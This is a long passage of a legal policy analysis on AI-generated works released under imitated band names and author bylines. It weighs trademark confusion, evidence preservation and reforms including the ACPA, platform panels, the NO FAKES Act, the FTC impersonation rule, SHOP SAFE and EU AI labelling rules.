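Trademark offices also judge likelihood of confusion when they decide whether to register a name. FTI Consulting's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) matches AI methods to the thirteen *DuPont* factors, the American trademark office's counterpart to the *Sleekcraft* list. The study was published by the International Trademark Association (INTA), whose members are mostly brand owners and their lawyers. INTA knew of no office with a fully integrated AI system for this analysis. The study identifies poor data, bias and systems that drift over time as risks, and recommends that AI assist examiners without replacing their judgment.

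Readers disagree about how far the study goes. Robertson (2026), in *AI could improve confusion analysis in trademark examination*, takes it to argue that offices around the world should expand their use of AI. INTA's *AI and Trademarks* (2026), an introduction to a podcast about the study, says the study "does not advocate for or against AI". The study's executive summary is closer to Robertson's reading, because it says the time is ripe to consider further adoption.

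A panelist at the study's launch doubted that such software would produce a confusion score that a court or platform would accept, Tushnet (2026) reports in *INTA report on AI and likely confusion analysis*. The panelist's reason was that there is no objective measure of the right answer, or even of consistency, so software may mainly change how the public sees the decisions. People who now complain that examiners are inconsistent might complain less about software that was no more accurate. Greenbaum objects that software for checking new names finds obvious visual matches but often misses names that sound alike, and that it doesn't account for how buyers think.

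### When software does the choosing

IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* argues that a brand owner has no case when an AI assistant chooses the product. People increasingly ask an assistant to shop for them, for example to find the best headphones under $300, and it compares reviews and picks a pair. The article reasons that the assistant can't be confused about who made the headphones, so there is no confusion for a court to find.

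A request that names no brand may involve little confusion at the time of purchase. Someone who asks for a good introduction to jazz and receives a book by "Frank Gioia" wasn't looking for Ted Gioia. But the buyer may notice the byline when the book arrives and wrongly connect it with Ted Gioia, and courts recognize confusion that arises after a sale.

The argument is much weaker when the request includes a name. If a fan asks an assistant to play the new King Gizzard record and it plays King Lizard Wizard, the software has made the mistake that the article says it can't make, and so has the fan who goes on listening. The statute could cover such cases because it applies to uses likely "to cause mistake, or to deceive" as well as those likely to cause confusion, and Congress deleted a reference to "purchasers" from the test in 1962.

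Mistakes by AI assistants might be easier to prove than mistakes by people. At almost no cost, an expert could give several assistants the same request a few hundred times each and record how often they chose the fake. The expert would have to note the version and date of each model, because an update could change the result. No court appears to have ruled on this kind of evidence, and a judge would probably still want to know what the person who made the request believed.

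### What a name holder should keep

Fakes disappear quickly, sometimes because the name holder's own complaint succeeded, and the evidence usually disappears with them. A name holder who may want to sue should save the evidence before complaining.

- The listing as buyers saw it: dated screenshots or a screen recording of the artist page or book listing, its web address, and the search that led to it, with the real name's position in the same results. An expert can rebuild the page for a survey from these.
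- The work itself: a recording of each song, or a purchased copy of the book with the receipt.
- Every message from someone who was mistaken, in its original wording, with a note of how that person found the fake.
- Play counts, sales ranks and playlist appearances on several dates, so that there is a denominator later.
- Other fakes that seem to share an uploader, with the label names, credits and cover styles that connect them.
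- Evidence that the public knew the real name before the fake appeared, such as sales, press coverage and tour dates.

The name holder should also write to the platform and the distributor early and ask them to keep their records of searches, plays, payments and account details. Otherwise they may delete the data on their usual schedule, and nobody else can tell how many of the plays came from bots.

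An online poll asking fans whether they were fooled isn't worth running. A federal court in Pennsylvania excluded an AOL "instant poll" in 2007, and Diamond and colleagues explain that people who volunteer for such polls aren't representative, however many reply. Asking followers to say they were confused also makes the unprompted messages a band already has look less spontaneous.

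## Which changes would close which gaps

Suppose a band finds 1,000 AI-generated artist pages, each under a slightly different version of its name, and domain-name panels could hear complaints about them at current prices. WIPO charges $1,500 for a single-panelist complaint covering one to five names, so the band would need 200 complaints and pay $300,000 in fees alone. Putting ten names in each complaint, at $2,000 per complaint, would reduce the fees to $200,000. If the uploader spent a dollar on each page, the whole set cost $1,000. The dollar is a guess, but the uploader would have to spend $200 a page to match even the lower total.

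The actual cost depends on how many uploaders made the pages. The UDRP's rules let one complaint cover several names only if the same holder registered them (CircleID, 2016), so 1,000 separate uploaders would mean 1,000 complaints and $1.5 million. If one uploader made all the pages, the band might pay far less than $200,000, because WIPO negotiates the fee for more than ten names. Two-thirds of the standard fee goes to the panelist, and the hardest question is often whether the registrant had an honest reason for the name. With one uploader, the panelist has to answer it only once. A change in the law or in platforms' practice would therefore help most if it let a name holder deal with an uploader once, or if it made each further fake cost the uploader something.

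### Suing a long list of sellers

Brand owners can already sue in bulk. In a Schedule A case, a company brings one suit against dozens or hundreds of online sellers, mostly in China, and lists their store names in an attachment headed "Schedule A". The company usually asks the judge for an order before the sellers know about the suit, and marketplaces then freeze the sellers' accounts. Some sellers settle to get their money back, and many of the rest never appear and lose. Filing a federal suit costs about $400 however many defendants it names, or forty cents per defendant for 1,000 defendants.

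The method suits brand owners because sellers hide and reopen under new names, as uploaders do. But Bloomberg Law's *IP Lawsuits With Hundreds of Defendants Demand Detailed Filings* notes that much of the litigation happens under seal and can catch legitimate sellers. The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *A Sad Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation* (2023) that brand owners extract settlements without meeting basic procedural safeguards, helped by deferential judges and by marketplaces that fear liability themselves.

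Transnational Litigation Blog's *Scholarship Critical of "Schedule A" Cases* collects scholars' objections to these lawsuits. Serving court papers by email on defendants in China probably breaches the Hague Service Convention, the treaty on serving papers abroad. American courts may often lack power over the foreign merchants. Federal rules let a plaintiff join defendants in one case only if the claims against them share a transaction or occurrence, and claims against hundreds of unrelated shops may not. Judges also issue preliminary injunctions without the notice that the rules require.

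Judges in Chicago, where most of these suits begin, have grown more skeptical. In August 2025 Judge Kness rejected the model in a case brought by Eicher Motors. Crouch (2025), in *After “Schedule A”*, considers the opinion the most thorough judicial examination of the model so far, but sees a gap in enforcement against foreign sellers if courts abandon the model. In January 2026 Judge Blakey dismissed a suit by the amplifier maker Marshall, whose lawyers had already conceded to other judges three times that they could not sue the same sellers together. According to *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme*, on Eric Goldman's blog, some Chicago judges still allow hundreds of defendants in one case, while others make it practically impossible.

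Pressure on Schedule A suits has continued since. The Fashion Law's *Chrome Hearts Ruling Adds to Pressure on the “Schedule A” Model* (2026) reports that in May a judge split six sellers off from a suit by the fashion label Chrome Hearts. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a Chicago judge who paused his Schedule A cases, although the court's website offers a template for them. New Jersey's federal court has adopted standing instructions for such suits, much of them taken from a Pittsburgh judge, according to *Schedule A*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog.

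For imitated names, the model would help least in the cases where it is easiest to justify. If one uploader runs forty fake acts, the band can bring an ordinary suit against that uploader. A long list of defendants helps only when the uploaders are unrelated, which is when the objection to joining them in one suit is strongest. A near-identical name is also a poor reason to freeze someone's account without a hearing. A judge who sees only the band's list cannot tell an impostor from an honest namesake, who would learn of the case when her royalties stopped. Most altered names would not count as counterfeits either, so the band couldn't threaten the large fixed awards that push sellers to settle.

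### Extending the ACPA to profile names

Congress could extend the ACPA, as Kahf and Torborg want, by adding a few words to its definition of a domain name, for example "any name under which a person opens an account, or offers a work to the public, on an online service". The words "or offers a work to the public" are needed to cover a byline such as "Frank Gioia", which isn't the name of anyone's account.

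The amendment would raise uploaders' financial risk, relative to what they spend, more than any other proposal. At the ACPA's minimum statutory damages of $1,000 per name, 1,000 fake pages that cost $1,000 to make would expose the uploader to $1 million in liability. The amendment would keep the factor that favors people using their own legal names. If Congress extended the provision that allows suits against the name itself, a band could ask a court to cancel an artist page without finding the uploader, though it would win no money that way.

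The name holder would still need a lawyer. She would also need a trademark, so a first-time novelist could not use the statute. An impersonator who hides abroad may never pay damages, and fixed damages did little to stop John Zuccarini.

Fixed damages per account could also be harsh on less serious offenders. Someone who uses one name on ten services would owe at least $10,000 if a court counted each account separately and found bad faith. The magistrate judge in the Athene case recommended about $2 million, largely by counting this way. Congress could avoid this harshness by setting damages per name instead of per account, which would still punish anyone who invents a thousand variants.

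### Panels for artist pages and bylines

Distributors and self-publishing services could write a version of the UDRP into their terms, requiring uploaders to answer complaints before an outside panelist. The complainant would have to show that the name is confusingly similar to one she already uses for the same kind of work, that the uploader has no legitimate interest in it, and that the uploader chose it in bad faith. If she won, the company would remove the work and close the account.

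Charging per account would deal with the $300,000 problem, because a thousand pages from one account would count as one dispute. A few distributors could cover much of the music trade, but the scheme would work poorly if only one joined, because uploaders it rejected could go to another distributor.

Even WIPO's fastest service, which costs $4,000, takes up to a month after a case begins, which is too slow for a fake like King Lizard Wizard. The platform would have to hold the uploader's royalties in the meantime, or the uploader would profit before the panel decided.

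The UDRP's rules on identity would also be a bad model. Complainants learn who the registrant is soon after they file, and since March 2026 one who withdraws before WIPO formally notifies the registrant loses only $100 of the fee, down from $500. Revera's *WIPO’s new fee structure creates privacy disclosure risk for domain registrants* points out that this makes it very cheap to learn who owns an address. If a music service copied these rules, an annoyed celebrity could unmask an anonymous parodist just as cheaply. A platform could avoid this by showing the uploader's identity only to the panelist until the complainant wins.

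### Adding names to the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act in its present form covers voices and visual likenesses. Congress could amend it to ban crediting a work to a living person who had no part in it, whether under that person's name or a variation that people are likely to mistake for it. British law gives people a right not to be falsely named as an author, which would be a sensible model because it doesn't restrict titles, reviews or biographies.

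The author in case B, the generated book under an altered byline, would benefit greatly because she would not have to be famous, could send a notice instead of suing, and could get a subpoena for the uploader's name. At $5,000 per work, an uploader of 1,000 fakes would owe $5 million, though she might not be able to collect it. Bands would need a separate provision for group names.

Dropping the requirement of secondary meaning, or public recognition of the name, would let beginners claim protection, but it would also remove a way to tell whose name is being imitated. "J. Friedmann" could be a variation on the names of hundreds of people, and each of them would have a right to complain. A statute could instead require evidence that the uploader had a particular person in mind, such as the same subject, a similar cover or a copied biography.

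This change would hurt the second Jane Friedman most. A platform that received a notice would probably remove her book, and the bill's counter-notice procedure could keep it offline for her whole launch. An exception for people using their own names would help only if platforms checked whether it applied before removing anything. Senators who already object to the bill on free speech grounds would probably object more to a version that covered names.

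### The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule

Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, 16 CFR part 461, has prohibited impersonating government bodies and businesses. It forbids people to falsely pose as a business or claim its affiliation or endorsement, directly or by implication, if the falsehood is material, meaning likely to affect what people do. The rule plainly covers case C, the misspelled company address. It may already cover case A, the songs under a shortened band name, because it defines businesses to include partnerships and other entities that provide goods or services, which describes most working bands. It does not cover impersonation of an author who writes under her own name.

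The FTC proposed to fill that gap on March 1, 2024. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) would add a ban on impersonating individuals and change the rule's title to match. It would also extend liability to some of those who help impersonators by, in the FTC's description, knowingly giving scammers the means to harm consumers. That extension could matter more than the ban, because it might reach a distributor that kept serving an account after learning that all forty of its acts were fakes, whatever courts decide about trademark law after *Cox*.

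The proposal has made little progress. The consumer group TINA.org submitted comments about fake celebrity endorsements and dating profiles, and its timeline, *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, ends with an informal hearing on January 17, 2025. When the FTC next took up the rule, in September 2026, it still used the rule's old title, which mentions only government and businesses.

That September notice concerns a different problem: the FTC (2026) is considering whether to update the rule to address platforms' part in promoting impersonation scams. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the agency is looking at how platforms optimize advertising and has proposed no specific changes. Comments were due by November 30, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. MediaPost's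 *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the notice as saying that platforms profit from optimizing ads "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". The same is largely true of Release Radar, which found listeners for King Lizard Wizard, but a rule written for ads would probably not cover a playlist.

The FTC can act quickly against look-alike names when it chooses to. After it wrote to registrars, they took down 13 websites that imitated the agency, including reporfraud-ftc-gov.online, which drops the "t" from "report" (FTC). By late October 2026, the FTC had counted 19 such sites and more than $80 million in consumer redress since the rule took effect (Newsroom America).

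Extending the FTC's impersonation rule to individuals would help most against uploaders who cause large losses or operate at great scale. Private parties can't sue under the rule, so a name holder could only report an impersonator to the FTC. The agency has to choose among many scams and may pass over a fake song, since subscribers who hear it lose no money. The extension would also be one of the safer changes for honest people, because someone who publishes under her own name isn't impersonating anyone.

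### Screening sellers

Senator Coons, who leads the NO FAKES Act, has also sponsored the SHOP SAFE Act with Senator Thom Tillis. The House text, U.S. Congress' *SHOP SAFE Act of 2024* (2024), would add a form of contributory liability to the Lanham Act, making some online marketplaces liable for counterfeits that other people sell on them. Marketplaces could avoid liability by following best practices, which include vetting sellers, screening goods and dealing with repeat offenders. Brand owners would have to tell them in advance which marks to look for. According to the summary from Senator Coons's office, the bill covers only goods that affect health or safety.

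As written, the bill would not cover any of the imitators in cases A to C. A song isn't a product that can injure anyone, and a near-identical name is rarely a counterfeit of a registered mark. Bad medical advice can do harm, but the bill probably wouldn't cover the health guides sold under Eric Topol's name either, because its sponsors had faulty products in mind. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and its sponsors do not seem to have revived it.

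Opponents thought the bill went too far even for goods. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, called it misguided in *U.S. House Reintroduces Bill Enabling Trademark Owners to Target U.S. Companies* (2024) and pointed to brand registration programs and tools that already remove confirmed counterfeits. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the INFORM Act already provided the protections and that the bill would only create more barriers for sellers. But ITIF, the research group the Center is affiliated with, told Congress in July 2026 that existing enforcement had not given some large marketplaces enough reason to improve. ITIF accepts in *Testimony Regarding Legislative Proposals to Strengthen Consumer Protection* (2026) that no marketplace can catch every fraud, but wants each one to meet reasonable standards of seller accountability.

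The bill's structure is more useful than its scope. It protects marketplaces that check their sellers, and checking a seller costs the same whether the seller has one listing or a thousand. A similar arrangement for music distributors and self-publishing services would have to cover infringing names as well as counterfeits. The duty could be limited to what a service can verify, namely who the uploader is, where the money goes, and how many complaints the account has received.

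### What platforms could do without a new law

Friedman asked Amazon for some of these measures in 2023, and Spotify and YouTube have adopted parts of others.

- Checking new names against existing ones before release. An earlier invented example had a music service whose check raised about 1,050 alerts a day to find 50 fakes. Suppose the service also looked for a further warning sign, such as an account that imitates several acts or credits a real band's singer. If 40 of the 50 fakes show such a sign, and only one in 50 of the honest tracks that the name check flagged does, staff would get 60 alerts a day, and two in three would be fakes. The other ten fakes would go out and wait for a complaint.
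- Verifying profiles. A badge helps someone who is comparing two pages. It does nothing for a listener who hears a song in an automatic playlist, and it makes a new act without a badge look suspicious.
- Accepting complaints without a trademark registration. Friedman could have sent Amazon a list of her earlier books and a link to her website. Domain panels accept that kind of evidence, and a reviewer could check it in a few minutes. The platform would need some penalty for people who lie.
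- Holding back payment. This removes the reason for most impersonation, and the platform can reverse it if the uploader turns out to be honest.
- Blocking re-uploads. Because fingerprints stop only identical files, blocking the uploader's bank details and identity documents would work better. A musician whom one distributor banned by mistake could lose every route to the public, though, if distributors shared the list.

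Congress is considering a bill that could weaken payment holds. The *Online Sellers' Bill of Rights Act of 2026*, from Representative Becca Balint's office, starts from a finding that dominant marketplaces have outsized power over sellers and give them too little due process. It would limit certain holds on inventory and funds to 30 days, according to *A Bill of Rights for Whom?* from Project DisCo, a site run by CCIA. Project DisCo agrees that sellers should learn why a platform has acted and get a chance to respond, but it thinks the bill would make fraud harder to control. If a similar limit applied to royalties, an impersonator would often be paid before a panel on the usual two-month schedule had reached a decision. The bill still addresses a real complaint, because a seller whose money a platform holds indefinitely is in much the same position as a defendant in a Schedule A case.

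### AI labels

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, although the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies that make AI generators must mark the output in a form software can detect. Generators already on the market in August had until December 2 to comply, and nobody has to mark older content, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. People who use generators professionally must visibly label deep fakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*.

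The European Commission's (2026) July guidelines treat AI-generated music that resembles the individual style of existing artists as a creative deep fake. In case A, the uploader therefore owes listeners a disclosure, but only a light one that does not spoil the song. The disclosure duty mostly does not cover case B. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* stresses how narrow the duty on text is, and a generated guide to jazz is hardly a matter of public interest. An uploader could also try to avoid the duty by claiming to have read the guide through.

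A label would not show that the name is false. Listeners who saw "AI-generated" under King Lizard Wizard might conclude that King Gizzard had started using AI, which would be a further injury to that band. An uploader who lies about a name can also lie about the software. The generator's hidden mark is more reliable because the uploader doesn't add it, and the Commission encourages platforms to preserve such marks. But the mark is designed to record how the content was made, not who made it, so a name holder cannot use it to find the uploader.

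The guidelines help name holders by making clear that a label does not affect whether content infringes a trademark, and that platforms must judge infringement complaints by trademark law alone. The marks could also help platforms decide which similar names to review first, though the parodist and the second Jane Friedman in case D may have used the same generators as impersonators.

### The changes against the four cases

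| Change | Reaches the imitator? | How fast | What the name holder must prove | Spares the honest namesake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPA extended to profile names | A and C; B if the author has secondary meaning | Months or years | A trademark, a similar name, bad faith | Yes, if she can afford to defend a suit |
| Panels under platform contracts | A and B; the UDRP covers C | One to two months | Earlier use, no legitimate interest, bad faith | Usually, if she answers in time |
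| Names in the NO FAKES Act | B; A only with a provision for bands; not C | Days | That the name refers to her | Poorly; her book may be offline for weeks |
| FTC rule extended to individuals | C and probably A already; B as well | Whenever the FTC acts | Nothing herself; the FTC proves a material falsehood | Yes |
| SHOP SAFE as written | None | Not applicable | A counterfeit of a registered mark | Yes |
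| Platform measures | A and B; not C | Before release, or days after | Earlier use of the name | Yes, if staff check her identity first |
| AI labels | None directly | At upload | Nothing | Yes |

The changes that work within days leave the decision to a platform's staff, while those with a neutral decision-maker take a month or more. A platform could reduce the harm from its own mistakes by starting with steps it can undo. After a credible complaint, it could hold the royalties and take the page out of automatic playlists, but leave the page online and give the uploader two weeks to send identification or explain the parody. The second Jane Friedman would wait longer for her money, but her book would stay on sale. A new act could still lose its release week, so a complaint about the name alone should not be enough to trigger these steps. If the uploader of 1,000 fake pages didn't reply,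 the platform could close the whole account after a single complaint from the band.

Platforms have little reason to set up such a system on their own, and they will have less if courts apply *Cox* to trademarks. Congress could offer them the bargain in SHOP SAFE, which would protect platforms from trademark suits if they check uploaders, hold payments and answer complaints. To give platforms a reason to accept, the same statute would have to make them liable if they keep serving an uploader they know to be infringing. Technology companies would resist that liability, as they resisted SHOP SAFE.

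A first-time novelist would still have trouble showing that an altered byline refers to her. The best evidence is usually in the uploader's account, which might hold thirty other books under slightly altered names, each published within days of the original, but she can see only the one that imitates hers. She would benefit more from a rule requiring Amazon to review the account after any plausible complaint about a single book than from a wider definition of a trademark.

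None of the changes would do much to stop someone who opens a new account with false papers for each batch of fakes. Checking bank details makes this harder only for people who want royalties, since they need an account to receive them. A payment hold would not have deterred the operators of the Doppelganger sites, who imitated newspapers to spread propaganda.
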